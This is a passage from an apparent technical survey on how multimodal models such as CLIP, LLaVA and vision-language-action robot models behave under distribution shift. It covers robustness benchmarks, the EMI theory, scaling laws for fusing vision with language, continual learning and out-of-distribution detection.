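Most of the gains are under one point, and picking the best of many settings for each task tends to exaggerate them. A larger gap helped on three tasks and a smaller one on two. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* reports that narrowing the gap in a trained model can make performance worse, whether by shifting the embeddings or by deleting the few dimensions that most separate image and text embeddings. Other researchers have instead retrained CLIP from scratch to reduce the gap. Papers such as *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) still describe the gap in current models of this kind.

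### Perturbing images and text separately

The size of the gap says little about how a model copes with unusual inputs, which researchers have to test directly. Qiu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Multimodal Image-Text Models under Distribution Shift*, altered either the images or the text in existing datasets and tested 12 models on five tasks:

- finding the right caption for an image, or the right image for a caption
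- judging whether a statement about a pair of images is true
- judging whether an image supports a sentence
- writing captions
- generating images from captions

The researchers used 17 kinds of image perturbation, mostly the noise, blur, weather and digital effects from ImageNet-C, each at five strengths. The 16 text perturbations ranged from typing errors to swapped words and sentences rewritten in another style. The researchers automatically compared each altered sentence with the original and discarded those whose meaning had changed too much.

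Their measure, the MultiModal Impact score (MMI), is the relative fall in performance:

MMI = (s_c − s_p) / s_c

where s_c is the score on clean data and s_p the score on perturbed data. A model that falls from 80 to 72 has an MMI of 10%. Unlike effective robustness, this doesn't compare the model with others of equal clean accuracy.

The table shows results for matching images and captions on Flickr30K, a set of captioned photos. The score is the sum of six percentages, which measure how often the right match is among the top 1, 5 or 10 results when searching from image to caption and from caption to image. The maximum is 600. TCL and ALBEF are models from the same period as CLIP. "Tuned" means fine-tuned for this task.

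| Model | Clean | Altered images | MMI | Altered text | MMI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 533.7 | 499.2 | 6.5% | 492.3 | 7.8% |
| CLIP, tuned | 544.3 | 499.3 | 8.3% | 512.0 | 5.9% |
| TCL, zero-shot | 563.8 | 427.4 | 24.2% | 501.9 | 11.0% |
| TCL, tuned | 573.4 | 516.2 | 10.0% | 543.9 | 5.1% |
| ALBEF, tuned | 577.7 | 527.3 | 8.7% | 551.5 | 4.5% |

Fine-tuning CLIP raised its clean score by almost 11 points and helped with altered text, but it did not improve its score on altered images. Fine-tuning on ImageNet had similarly failed to help under shift. Without fine-tuning, TCL beat CLIP by 30 points on clean photos but trailed it by 72 points on altered ones, so a clean score can be a poor guide to performance under shift.

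Zoom blur, which looks as if the camera zoomed in while taking the picture, was usually the most harmful image perturbation. It lowered zero-shot CLIP's score by 14% and zero-shot TCL's by 55%. Blur resembling frosted glass lowered CLIP's score by less than 1%. However, redrawing the photos in another artistic style hurt CLIP slightly more than zoom blur did.

In text, small spelling changes did far more harm than rewriting the sentence. Typing errors such as "bowk" for "bowl" lowered zero-shot CLIP's score by 19%, while a more formal style lowered it by 0.4%. One likely reason is that a misspelled word reaches the model as an unfamiliar sequence of tokens, and a caption has few other words to make up for it. Qiu and colleagues found the same weakness in the image generator Stable Diffusion. When they gave it captions with typing errors, an object detector found about 12% fewer of the expected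 objects in its pictures, but a formal style made almost no difference.

Qiu and colleagues conclude that the models are more sensitive to changes in images than in text. That holds for most results in the table, but not for zero-shot CLIP. The comparison also depends on how strong the researchers made each perturbation, and blurs and typing errors have no common scale of strength.

Models with only one kind of input had the same weak points. Zoom blur hurt ordinary ImageNet classifiers most, and spelling changes hurt language models most. Much of the fragility may therefore come from how a model processes each input, before it combines them. All these shifts were synthetic, so the results are weak evidence about how models handle natural ones. Many of the synthetic shifts are also common in web photos, unlike the distortions in LAION-C.

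### Measuring shift in a chat model

Chat models that accept images are harder to test because they can answer with any text. In 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4V, which accepts images, Han and colleagues published a preliminary investigation of how it adapts to distribution shifts. *Understanding Multimodal LLMs Under Distribution Shifts* (Oh, Fang and colleagues, 2025) cites this study among several reports that these models struggle in specialized fields such as medicine and chemistry. It argues that the reports gave scores without explaining how much of a drop in performance came from the images and how much from the text, and it proposes a theory to explain this.

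It starts from mutual information, which measures how much one variable tells us about another:

I(X; Y) = E [ ln ( p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y)) ) ]

Here X is the image and question together, and Y is the answer. If a model answers "yes" to everything, the mutual information is 0. If two equally common questions always get two different answers, it is ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

Mutual information alone is a poor way to compare fields, because answers vary more in some than in others. Oh and colleagues therefore subtract the mutual information of good reference answers. For a dataset P, the effective mutual information (EMI) is

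EMI(P) = I_P(X; model's answer) − I_P(X; reference answer)

For example, suppose a model's mutual information is 2.0 on general questions and 1.0 on medical ones, while that of the reference answers is 2.2 and 1.1. The EMI is then −0.2 on general questions and −0.1 on medical ones, so the model is closer to the reference on the medical questions even though its mutual information is half as high. EMI resembles effective robustness.

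EMI measures whether answers depend on the input, not whether they are right. A model that swapped the answers to the two questions above would always be wrong but have the same mutual information as a perfect one. Oh and colleagues prove that EMI stays close to a standard measure of preference between answers, but only if the model's answers already resemble the reference answers. If the average KL divergence between the model's answers and the reference answers is δ, the two measures differ by at most δ + 4.4 · δ^(1/8). Even for δ = 0.01, this bound is about 2.5.

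### A bound on the loss

The main result limits how much EMI can fall between familiar data P and shifted data Q. In its simpler form, it is

EMI(P) − EMI(Q) ≤ Ĥ · [ √D(P_v, Q_v) + √D(P_t, Q_t) ] + 8 · (δ_P + δ_Q)^(1/4)

- D(P_v, Q_v) measures how far the images have shifted, and D(P_t, Q_t) does the same for the text. D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. It is 0 for identical distributions and ln 2 for distributions with no overlap.
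- Ĥ is the largest combined uncertainty, over all inputs, of the reference answers and the model's answers. Shifts can matter more when many different answers are possible.
- δ_P and δ_Q limit how far the model's overall mix of answers differs from the reference mix on each dataset.

Suppose Ĥ = 2, the image divergence is 0.04 and the text divergence is 0.01. The input shift contributes 2 · (0.2 + 0.1) = 0.6, two thirds of it from the images. Even if δ_P + δ_Q is only 0.0001, the last term still adds 8 · 0.1 = 0.8. The bound is loose because the fourth root makes even tiny mismatches add a lot to it. Its usefulness in practice depends on whether it rises and falls with the real loss.

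The simple form assumes that the distribution of images given text, p(v | t), and the distribution of text given images, p(t | v), both stay the same, and that the right answer to a given input doesn't change. The first assumption is more restrictive than it looks, because if every question can occur with every image, the two distributions together determine how common each image and each question is, so these frequencies couldn't shift either.

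The general form drops these assumptions and adds

Ĥ · [ √D̄(P_t|v, Q_t|v) + √D̄(P_v|t, Q_v|t) ] + 4 · E_x [ D(P_y|x, Q_y|x)^(1/4) ]

where D̄ is a divergence averaged over images or questions and added up for the two datasets. The first part covers changes in which questions accompany which images. For example, ordinary photos of kitchens and ordinary questions about traffic may both be familiar but almost never occur together in training. The second part covers concept shift.

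### How well the bound tracked performance

Oh and colleagues tested four versions of LLaVA, with 7 or 13 billion parameters. For familiar data, they used questions about everyday photos, similar to those used to train LLaVA to follow instructions. They created 34 synthetic shifts by combining blur or frost in the image with typing errors or replaced words in the question. For 27 natural shifts, they combined photos from a more varied set with questions translated into German, Chinese, Korean, Greek, Arabic or Hindi.

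The researchers measured performance by win rate, the share of cases in which GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the model's answer to a reference answer. The win rate fell as the images or text moved further from the familiar data, and it fell more when both shifted than when only one did. EMI ranked the conditions in a similar order, and its rank correlation with the win rate was between 0.65 and 0.79 for synthetic shifts, depending on the model, and between 0.46 and 0.72 for natural ones.

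The loss in EMI had a correlation of 0.75 with the bound under synthetic shifts and 0.57 under natural ones, so the bound accounted for about 56% and 32% of the variation, respectively. With other ways of estimating the quantities, the correlation under natural shifts ranged from 0.27 to 0.66. Leaving out the last term, which requires reference answers, weakened the relation but did not remove it. A developer could therefore use unlabeled images and questions to judge roughly which new setting is riskiest, but not to predict the size of the loss.

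This supports the theorem less strongly than it seems to. Translating every question while keeping the same photos changes which questions accompany each photo, which breaks an assumption of the simple form of the theorem that Oh and colleagues tested. They also estimated both the loss and the bound using embeddings from the same existing models, so a quirk of those models could make the two rise and fall together. They left shifts caused by spurious correlations for later work.

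### Missing and conflicting inputs

A missing image is an extreme visual shift for a model that always had one in training. The training and test images have no overlap, so their divergence is at its maximum of ln 2. In *Shift Happens*, an abstract for a workshop on multimodal models, Ni and Goyal name missing inputs as one reason that models with good benchmark scores fail unpredictably in real use.

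Such failures can be hard to notice because a model may give a plausible answer without using the picture. A model asked the color of a banana can say "yellow" from the wording alone. *HumanSightBench* (2026) warns that models can partly solve some visual benchmarks in this way. If the photo shows a green banana, a model that relies on the wording will be wrong. Text inside a picture can also mislead a model, as it does CLIP.

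When a model's inputs conflict, people can disagree about which one it should trust. Asking the same question once as text and once as an image avoids this problem because the right answer stays the same. *Cross-Modal Consistency in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) tested GPT-4V this way, using tasks that lose no information when converted, and found that the model did better with text.

van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *Same Content, Different Answers*, extended the test to 15 newer models. They presented each problem as text, as an image and as a mixture of the two. None of the models reasoned consistently across the three forms, though some were much more consistent than others.

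The inconsistency remained when van Sprang and colleagues controlled for errors in reading the words in the image. Even when a model had recognized the text correctly, its performance depended on the color and resolution of the image and on how many tokens the model used to represent it, but not on the font. A person who pastes a screenshot of a question may therefore get a different answer from someone who types the same question.

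Models answered more consistently when their internal representations of matching text and images were more similar. Van Sprang and colleagues suggest that the inconsistent answers arise because the models represent text and images in separate regions, as CLIP does. The correlation fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, since better training could improve both consistency and similarity. *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models* (2026) adds that comparing whole representations mixes the parts that carry the model's answer with parts that don't. Two representations could be far apart overall and still lead to the same answer.

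### Humanity's First Exam

By late 2026, the best models rarely failed simple questions about text or images, so researchers began to measure how dependable they were. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. One question shows several coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising. The questions come in families of four close variants, and the researchers gave each model repeated tries.

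The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right on every repeated try and every variant in a family, they averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, requiring consistency instead of a single success lowered scores by 8 to 80 points.

Part of the drop comes from requiring several correct answers in a row. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it would get four in a row right only 0.97⁴ ≈ 89% of the time. The lower score therefore isn't evidence of a new kind of failure, but it matters to anyone who wants to automate a task and can't check each answer.

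Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers. More reasoning time helped much less with visual questions than with text and symbols, perhaps because a model that misreads the picture then reasons from the wrong facts. The 73% is a share of the wrong answers rather than an error rate on images, and it depends on the mix of questions.

The exam is only indirect evidence about distribution shift because it doesn't compare familiar inputs with unfamiliar ones, and nobody outside the developers knows how common such pictures were in training. A model might miscount mugs because the scene is unusual, or because it often misses small details even in familiar scenes. The variants show that an answer can change when the question changes only slightly, as Omar and colleagues found for the wording of prompts. But answers can also vary when the same question is repeated, without any shift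 in the input.

Kelly and colleagues also chose starting questions that at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 had failed. As with ImageNet-A, this makes those models score lower than they would on easy questions in general. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the exam over six months. Some of that progress may reflect this selection, since the questions were not chosen based on newer models' failures.

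*HumanSightBench* avoids some of this problem because it confirms that people can solve its questions and does not use model performance to choose them. It has 2,876 short-answer questions covering seven kinds of visual task, from reading text to tracking objects, and it also found consistent weaknesses in models. Basic perception was therefore still a weak point in November 2026, even on questions that were not chosen because a model had failed them.

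## Adding vision and action to a language model

A language model trained only on text cannot process a photograph. LLaVA, an open chat model from 2023, adds vision in the usual way. Its vision encoder, CLIP's image network, turns the picture into embeddings, and a small adapter converts them into the same form as the language model's word embeddings. Developers then train the combined model on images paired with captions, questions and answers.

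This training is a distribution shift for the language model. The image embeddings are a new kind of input, and the text paired with them, often short captions, differs from the web pages and books used in pretraining. The model may lose some of its skill with text, and it may fail to use much of what the encoder can recognize.

### Image classification in early chat models

In *Investigating the Catastrophic Forgetting in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhai, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether chat models could still classify images as well as the encoders inside them. They showed each model a picture, listed the possible classes in the prompt, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the answer matched the label. All three chat models in the table contain the CLIP encoder in the top row. Accuracies are in percent.

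| Model | MNIST (digits) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | miniImageNet |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CLIP alone | 77.4 | 95.4 | 76.0 | 78.9 |
| LLaVA-7B | 57.0 | 56.7 | 34.5 | 14.1 |
| LLaVA-13B | 53.8 | 67.7 | 44.8 | 30.1 |
| Otter | 49.6 | 78.1 | 57.6 | 14.9 |

LLaVA's encoder stays frozen during training, so it can't have forgotten anything. Some of the wrong answers were also due to format, such as describing the scene instead of naming a class. When Zhai and colleagues matched each answer to the class name with the closest CLIP text embedding, LLaVA-7B's score on miniImageNet doubled to 28.4%, still far below CLIP's.

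Further fine-tuning on one dataset could make the models much worse on others. With the second scoring method, LLaVA-13B started at 46.4% on CIFAR-100. Three passes through CIFAR-10 lowered this to 33.1% when only the adapter was trainable, and to 9.1% when LoRA also changed the language model. A LLaVA model tuned on CIFAR-10 with LoRA labeled 95% of French bulldogs "dog" and 75% of aircraft carriers "ship", both CIFAR-10 classes. A model tuned on digits described a photo of an airplane with "The airplane is 8." The models' answers often still reflected roughly what was in the picture, but used the vocabulary of their latest training.

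### Why the encoder's knowledge did not reach the answer

*Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?* (Zhang, Unell and colleagues, 2024) reports the same weakness in ten chat models. Given the list of ImageNet classes, GPT-4 Turbo correctly classified 60.6% of the photos, compared with 74.8% for CLIP ViT-L/14. LLaVA-1.5-7B, which contains that CLIP model, scored 22.8%, but it had to answer without the list because the 1,000 class names did not fit in its context.

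The researchers tested several explanations on LLaVA:

- Rewording the prompt changed ImageNet accuracy by about 3 points at most.
- Choosing the class name to which the model gave the highest probability, instead of letting it write freely, raised accuracy to 35.3%. Correcting for names that the model favored regardless of the image raised it to 47.6%.
- A simple classifier trained on the features in the model's last layer reached 77.1%, so most of the visual information had survived the journey through the language model.
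- Fine-tuning the adapter to write the class names gave 85.7%, about the same as fine-tuning a classifier on CLIP's own features (85.2%). Generating text was therefore not a worse way to learn classification.

The remaining explanation was the training data. LLaVA recognized 82.7% of photos from classes that appeared more than 10,000 times in its training data, but only 3.0% from classes that appeared fewer than 10 times. CLIP's accuracy did not vary with how often a class appeared in LLaVA's data. CLIP could distinguish a guinea pig from other animals, and the language model had been trained on text about guinea pigs, but the combined model needed examples that linked the images to the text. Training on captions that contained the class names worked nearly as well as training on explicit classification questions.

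Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned LLaVA on both ImageNet and LLaVA's original instruction data. This raised the model's ImageNet accuracy to 84.4%, and its score on factual questions about the objects in photos rose by 11.8 points, to 49.8%. Training on ImageNet alone lowered the score on those questions to 30.6%. As in text-only training, keeping some of the old data protected older abilities.

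### Corrected tests and newer models

Later models narrowed the gap with their image encoders but did not close it. Ghosh, Zhang and Schmidt (2026), in *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models*, tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions about flowers, pets, food and ImageNet objects, with wrong options chosen to make the questions hard. Molmo scored 68.4%, while its CLIP encoder scored 86.7%. The best model, Qwen2-VL, was only 4.6 points behind its encoder.

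They also varied the training and components of a LLaVA model. Training the language model as well as the adapter during the captioning stage improved this kind of recognition by 5.5 points, without lowering scores on general visual questions. A stronger language model helped both kinds of task about equally, while a stronger vision encoder mainly helped recognition.

Some of the apparent weakness came from the tests. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) relabeled the test photos for 625 ImageNet classes, allowing several correct labels per photo. They also matched any answer outside the list of classes to the nearest class name. With the new labels, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 76.4% to 82.4%, and that of SigLIP 2, a newer CLIP-style model, rose from 84.1% to 87.1%. The gap between them shrank from 7.7 points to 4.8. The best classifier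 trained on ImageNet stayed at about 90%, probably because it had learned ImageNet's labeling patterns as well as its objects.

GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL both date from 2024, so these results do not show how the strongest models of late 2026 compare with their encoders.

### A scaling law for adding images

Developers can add images to a finished language model, which is late fusion, or mix them into training from the first step, which is early fusion. Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, published in November, use one formula for both. They trained language models with a SigLIP 2 encoder attached, on web text and captioned images, and fitted the loss on each kind of data to

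L = L₀ + A · B^(−α) + σ · S · ρ(R) · Φ

The first two terms describe base learning. L₀ is the loss that would remain after unlimited training, and A · B^(−α) is the part that shrinks as the effective amount of training, B, grows.

B depends on an exchange rate between the two kinds of data, because a caption token does not teach a model as much about web text as a web-text token does. Suppose a model trains for T steps on text alone and then for D steps on a mixture in which a share R of the tokens comes from captioned images. The effective amounts are

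B_text = T + (1 − R + w_text · R) · D

B_caption = w_caption · T + (R + w_caption · (1 − R)) · D

The fitted values are w_text = 0.438 and w_caption = 0.013, so a caption token is worth a little under half a text token for learning text, while 1,000 text tokens are worth 13 caption tokens for learning captions. If T is 40,000 steps, D is 10,000 steps and R is 0.5, the model has effectively had about 47,200 steps of text training and 5,600 steps of caption training.

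The last term is the shift, which depends on how concentrated the captioned images are. Its sign, σ, is positive for text and negative for captions, because a higher share of captioned images makes the model worse at text and better at captions. S is the largest size the shift can reach, and

ρ(R) = kR / (kR + 1 − R)

is the fraction of it that a given mixture produces. The constant k sets how strongly the multimodal tokens pull the model away from text, relative to the pull of the text tokens in the other direction. Finally, Φ rises from 0 towards 1 as training on the mixture continues:

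Φ = 1 − (1 + (kR + 1 − R) · D / τ)^(−β)

### The text penalty for captions

For the effect of captions on text loss, the fit gives S = 0.741 and k = 0.105. The penalty therefore levels off at

0.741 × 0.105R / (0.105R + 1 − R)

At R = 0.5 this is 0.741 × 0.0525 / 0.5525 ≈ 0.07, which raises perplexity by about 7%. At R = 0.8 it is about 0.22, which raises perplexity by about 24%. Raising the share of captioned images from half to four fifths triples the penalty because less text remains to counteract their effect.

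Most of the penalty appears early in training. With τ = 32.8 steps and β = 0.463, a mixture with R = 0.8 reaches about 65% of its final penalty after 1,000 steps (roughly a billion tokens) and 87% after 10,000 steps.

The formula fails at R = 1, when no text remains. It gives a penalty of 0.74, but a model with about 300 million parameters that finished its training on captioned images alone had a text loss 2.9 higher than one trained with early fusion. Liew and colleagues therefore fitted the text penalty only for R up to 0.82. Within that range, the formula's typical error on runs left out of the fit was 0.004.

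The penalty also depends on the kind of text that accompanies the images. Web documents with pictures between the paragraphs read much like ordinary web pages. The fitted values for these documents are S = 0.182 and k = 0.185, which give a penalty of only about 0.03 at R = 0.5.

### Early against late fusion

With a fixed supply of text and captioned images, the order of training changes only the shift, not the effective amounts in the base terms. R stays low if the images are spread over the whole run and is high if they are saved for the end. The law therefore predicts that early fusion gives the lowest text loss and late fusion the lowest caption loss.

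Liew and colleagues tested this with a budget of about 56 billion tokens. The table shows their results for a model with about 1 billion parameters. HellaSwag tests everyday knowledge in text, and MME asks yes-or-no questions about images. The MME questions were rewritten as statements so that the model did not have to follow instructions. Both scores are in percent.

| Steps of text before images | Share of captioned images afterwards | Caption loss | Text loss | HellaSwag | MME |
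|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 (early fusion) | 45% | 0.966 | 3.026 | 48.6 | 70.6 |
| 16,000 | 63% | 0.930 | 3.079 | 47.0 | 71.2 |
| 24,000 | 78% | 0.903 | 3.159 | 45.7 | 70.9 |
| 32,000 (late fusion) | 100% | 0.871 | 5.854 | 31.4 | 68.4 |

The losses changed as predicted, but lower caption loss did not lead to better answers about images, possibly because answering visual questions also requires language ability, which late fusion had damaged. Lowering the learning rate at the end of training reduced the difference between early and late fusion without changing which was better for each loss.

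Late fusion's advantage on captions shrinks as models grow, but its disadvantage on text hardly changes. To account for model size, Liew and colleagues multiply the shift by N^(−γ), where N is the number of parameters. For captions γ is 0.5, so a model four times as large gets half the benefit from concentrated images. For text the fitted γ was only 0.02, and they set it to zero. Between the models with about 300 million and 1 billion parameters, late fusion's advantage in caption loss fell from 0.159 to 0.095, and its disadvantage in text loss fell from 2.90 to 2.83.

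In the formula, the vision advantage shrinks because its γ is positive and the text penalty stays because its γ is zero, but the formula does not explain why the two values differ. Perhaps a larger model has enough capacity to learn captions well even when they are diluted with text, so increasing their share of the data helps less. Extra capacity would not help as much with the text penalty if the penalty arises because the model's predictions have shifted from web pages toward captions. The largest model in these experiments had 3.5 billion parameters, and the comparison of early and late fusion went no higher than 1 billion, so applying the trend to today's large models is an extrapolation.

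Two other reports from 2026 favor early fusion more strongly. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) compares three schedules in which vision tokens make up a tenth of the total. Spreading them evenly through training gave scores of 43.8 on visual reasoning and 65.7 on reading text in images. Packing them into the last fifth of training, where they made up half of the tokens, gave 39.0 and 61.5. Early fusion was also slightly better on all three text measures. The third schedule, which introduced vision tokens halfway through training, scored between the other two on most tests.

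*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) also found that joint training from an early stage worked better than adding vision late or training on one modality after another. When vision was added late, training changed the visual parts of the model less, and the model relied more on what its language training made likely.

### Training on all modalities from scratch

Researchers who add images to a finished language model cannot easily separate the effects of the images from those of the earlier text training. Tong, Fan and colleagues therefore trained models from scratch on text, video, captioned images and recordings of movement (*Beyond Language Modeling*, 2026). The models learned to predict the next word and the next image.

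They compared a model trained on 520 billion tokens of text alone with models trained on that text plus about as many tokens of other data. Adding video without any words slightly improved the model's predictions of ordinary web text. Adding captioned images from the web made those predictions worse. Captions rewritten by another model, which were further from web text than the originals, had a larger negative effect. The decline in language performance therefore seems to come mainly from the wording of captions rather than the images. This fits the smaller decline that Liew and colleagues found for illustrated web documents, although the two groups measured it differently.

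The network's design also mattered. A Transformer layer has an attention part, which relates tokens to each other, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Giving text and images their own feed-forward parts lowered text perplexity from 15.9 to 15.1 without more computation per token. A mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many small feed-forward networks, lowered it further. By the end of training, more of these small networks were devoted to text than to images.

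Images and text require different amounts of data as models grow. Tong and colleagues estimated the best model size, N ∝ C^a, and the best number of training tokens, D ∝ C^b, for a given amount of computation C, so D ∝ N^(b/a).

| Model | Modality | a | b | b/a |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | Text | 0.47 | 0.53 | 1.13 |
| Ordinary | Images | 0.37 | 0.63 | 1.70 |
| Mixture of experts | Text | 0.41 | 0.59 | 1.44 |
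| Mixture of experts | Images | 0.36 | 0.64 | 1.78 |

In an ordinary model, the ideal ratio of image data to text data grows as N^0.57, where N is the number of parameters, so going from 1 billion to 100 billion parameters multiplies the ratio by about 14. With a mixture of experts, the same increase multiplies it by only about 5. A ratio that suits a small model could leave a large one with too few images, so copying it from small experiments is risky.

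### Repeated updates to vision-language models

A model that handles images and text can lose abilities when developers teach it one new task after another. In *Preventing Zero-Shot Transfer Degradation in Continual Learning of Vision-Language Models*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023) trained CLIP on 11 image datasets in sequence, including aircraft, flowers, food and satellite images, and measured its accuracy on datasets it had not yet been trained on. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered its average accuracy on these from 69.4% to 44.6%.

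Their method, ZSCL, uses two protections. While the model learns a new task, it also processes a separate collection of images and texts, and training penalizes it if the similarities it assigns between them differ from the original CLIP's. This collection does not have to be CLIP's own training data, which OpenAI never released. ZSCL also averages the model's weights during training, much as WiSE-FT averages the weights from before and after fine-tuning. With both protections, the model's accuracy on datasets it had not yet trained on was 68.1%, close to the original CLIP's. Its average accuracy on all 11 datasets after the last task was 83.6%, compared with 77.3% for ordinary fine-tuning.

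Eleven tasks make a short sequence, and extra protections against forgetting use computation that could go into learning. *A Practitioner's Guide to Continual Multimodal Pretraining* (Roth, Udandarao and colleagues, 2024) introduced a larger test, FoMo-in-Flux, which draws on 63 datasets and gives every method the same budget, counting both memory and computation. Methods designed to prevent forgetting, and methods that train few parameters, preserved more old knowledge than simple fine-tuning but learned less of the new. Combining simple fine-tuning with weight averaging between updates gave the best balance. In TiC-CLIP, averaging without old data had worked much less well than replay, but the FoMo-in-Flux runs could also use earlier data.

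### Training on actions

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and produces movements for a robot. Developers usually start from a vision-language model, hoping it will apply what it learned from the web to objects absent from the robot data. Google DeepMind's *RT-2* (2023) represented movements as strings of tokens, so the model could produce them the same way as words. Training the model on robot and web data together made it generalize better than training on robot data alone.

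Many later models add a separate network that produces smooth, continuous movements. This network starts with random weights, so its early errors are large. In *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025) found that letting these errors change the vision-language model slowed training and made the robot worse at using the model's existing knowledge. A random output layer causes similar damage when developers fine-tune CLIP. To protect the vision-language model, Driess and colleagues block the new network's gradients from reaching it and train it instead on movements written as tokens and on general image and text data.

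### Robots in changed surroundings

Researchers often test VLAs on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. Models train on demonstrations of the same tasks in nearly the same scenes, so scores mostly measure in-distribution performance.

*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) changes one factor at a time: the camera's position, the layout of objects, the robot's starting position, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background or the image noise. In some cases, modest changes lowered success rates from 95% to below 30%. Changes to the camera's position and the robot's starting position had the largest effects. A different camera angle moves every object in the image, so a model that has linked image positions directly to movements will reach for the wrong place.

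Rewording the instruction did much less harm, but this doesn't show that the models understand language well, because further tests found that they often ignored the instruction altogether. If each familiar scene always comes with the same task, a model can choose its movements from the picture alone, relying on a spurious correlation between scene and task.

*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) found the same problem with larger changes to objects, positions, instructions and surroundings. Models that succeeded more than 90% of the time on the original tasks fell to 0% in the hardest conditions. Some still made the learned grasping movement after the researchers replaced the target with an unrelated object, or the instruction with meaningless text.

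More varied data may help more than further demonstrations of the same kind. Tong and colleagues tested this for navigation, where a model predicts what a robot's camera will show after a movement and a planner uses the predictions to choose a route. They compared training on 100 billion tokens of navigation data with training on 50 billion tokens of navigation data and 50 billion of another kind. Adding general video gave the most accurate routes, and even plain text or captioned images helped more than the extra navigation data. In a separate test with 200 billion tokens, raising the share of navigation data above 1% brought almost no further improvement. However, navigation does not require contact with objects, so the same mixture may not be enough for grasping them.

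## Responding to shift at the time of use

More varied training data can prepare a model for shifts that its developers expect. When an unexpected input arrives, a deployed system can, without a new training run, flag the input, adjust the model to it, or get help from outside the model.

### Detecting unfamiliar text

An OOD detector gives each input a score and flags the input if the score crosses a threshold. For a language model, an obvious score is the probability it gives the text, but this is a product over all the tokens, so long texts get low probabilities whatever they are about.

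Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, compared two models instead:

S(x) = p_pretrained(x) / p_fine-tuned(x)

The pretrained model represents human language in general. Fine-tuning raises the probability of text like the fine-tuning data, so such text has a low ratio of pretrained to fine-tuned probability.

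For example, a model fine-tuned on newsgroup posts might give each token of a 200-token post a probability of 0.2, while the pretrained model gives 0.1. For each token of a 10-token comment about a film, the probabilities are 0.05 and 0.08. The fine-tuned model's log-probability is −322 for the post and −30 for the comment, so the familiar post is far less probable than the unfamiliar comment. The log of the ratio of the pretrained model's probability to the fine-tuned model's is −139 for the post and +4.7 for the comment, which correctly identifies the comment as the unfamiliar text.

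The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar text scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Familiar text | Unfamiliar text | AUROC, probability alone | AUROC, ratio |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Newsgroup posts | Short film comments (SST-2) | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| Newsgroup posts | Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.755 | 1.000 |
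| Requests that an assistant supports (CLINC150) | Other requests | 0.821 | 0.917 |
| Ordinary emails (Enron) | Spam | 0.721 | 0.991 |
| Ordinary text messages | Spam | 0.960 | 0.866 |

The newsgroup cases are easy, since an older method that measures distances between RoBERTa's embeddings also scored at least 0.99 on them. Such distances may behave differently in newer models. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) found in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* that LLaMA's embeddings spread evenly in all directions, unlike those of smaller BERT-type models. The ratio did worse on text messages, probably because spammers misspell words on purpose and the pretrained model handles such text poorly.

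Short questions contain too little text for a reliable ratio, so Zhang and colleagues also scored the specialized model's answers. When they asked a mathematics model whether the US has nuclear power plants, it calculated that 60% of 50 states is 30. On general yes-or-no questions, the ratio for the question alone had an AUROC of 0.13 for this model, and the ratio for the answer given the question had an AUROC of 0.75. For a law model, the ratio for the answer given the question had an AUROC of only 0.13, while the ratio for the answer alone reached 0.89. A developer may therefore need some off-topic questions to choose the right score, even though the method is meant for inputs nobody anticipated.

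### Detecting unfamiliar images

CLIP always picks the closest caption, so a bird classifier built on it will label a tree as some kind of bird. Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, used the same similarities to detect the tree. Their score, maximum concept matching, is

S(x) = max_i [ exp(s_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_j / τ) ]

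where s_i is the similarity between the image and the caption for class i, and τ is usually 1. A low score marks the image as unfamiliar.

The score measures how far the best match stands out from the others. Suppose two images are compared with ten classes, and each has a best similarity of 0.27. If the other nine similarities are 0.17 for the first image and 0.25 for the second, the scores are 0.109 and 0.102. The second image is more suspicious because it matches every class about equally well. On the full set of ImageNet classes, using the highest similarity alone let through 69.1% of unfamiliar images, while the full formula let through 42.7%.

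Those figures, like the ones below, are for CLIP ViT-B/16 with a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images.

| Familiar classes | Unfamiliar images accepted (%) |
|---|---:|
| 10 ImageNet classes | 0.3 |
| 20 ImageNet classes | 2.6 |
| 100 ImageNet classes | 32.6 |
| 1,000 ImageNet classes | 42.7 |
| 101 dishes (Food-101) | 1.9 |
| 200 kinds of bird (CUB-200) | 7.1 |

Detection gets harder as more ImageNet classes count as familiar, but 200 kinds of bird cause far fewer errors than 100 varied classes, so the variety of the classes seems to matter more than their number. The method also assumes one main object per photo. *GL-MCM* (Miyai, Yu and colleagues, 2023) addresses this limit by also scoring parts of the image.

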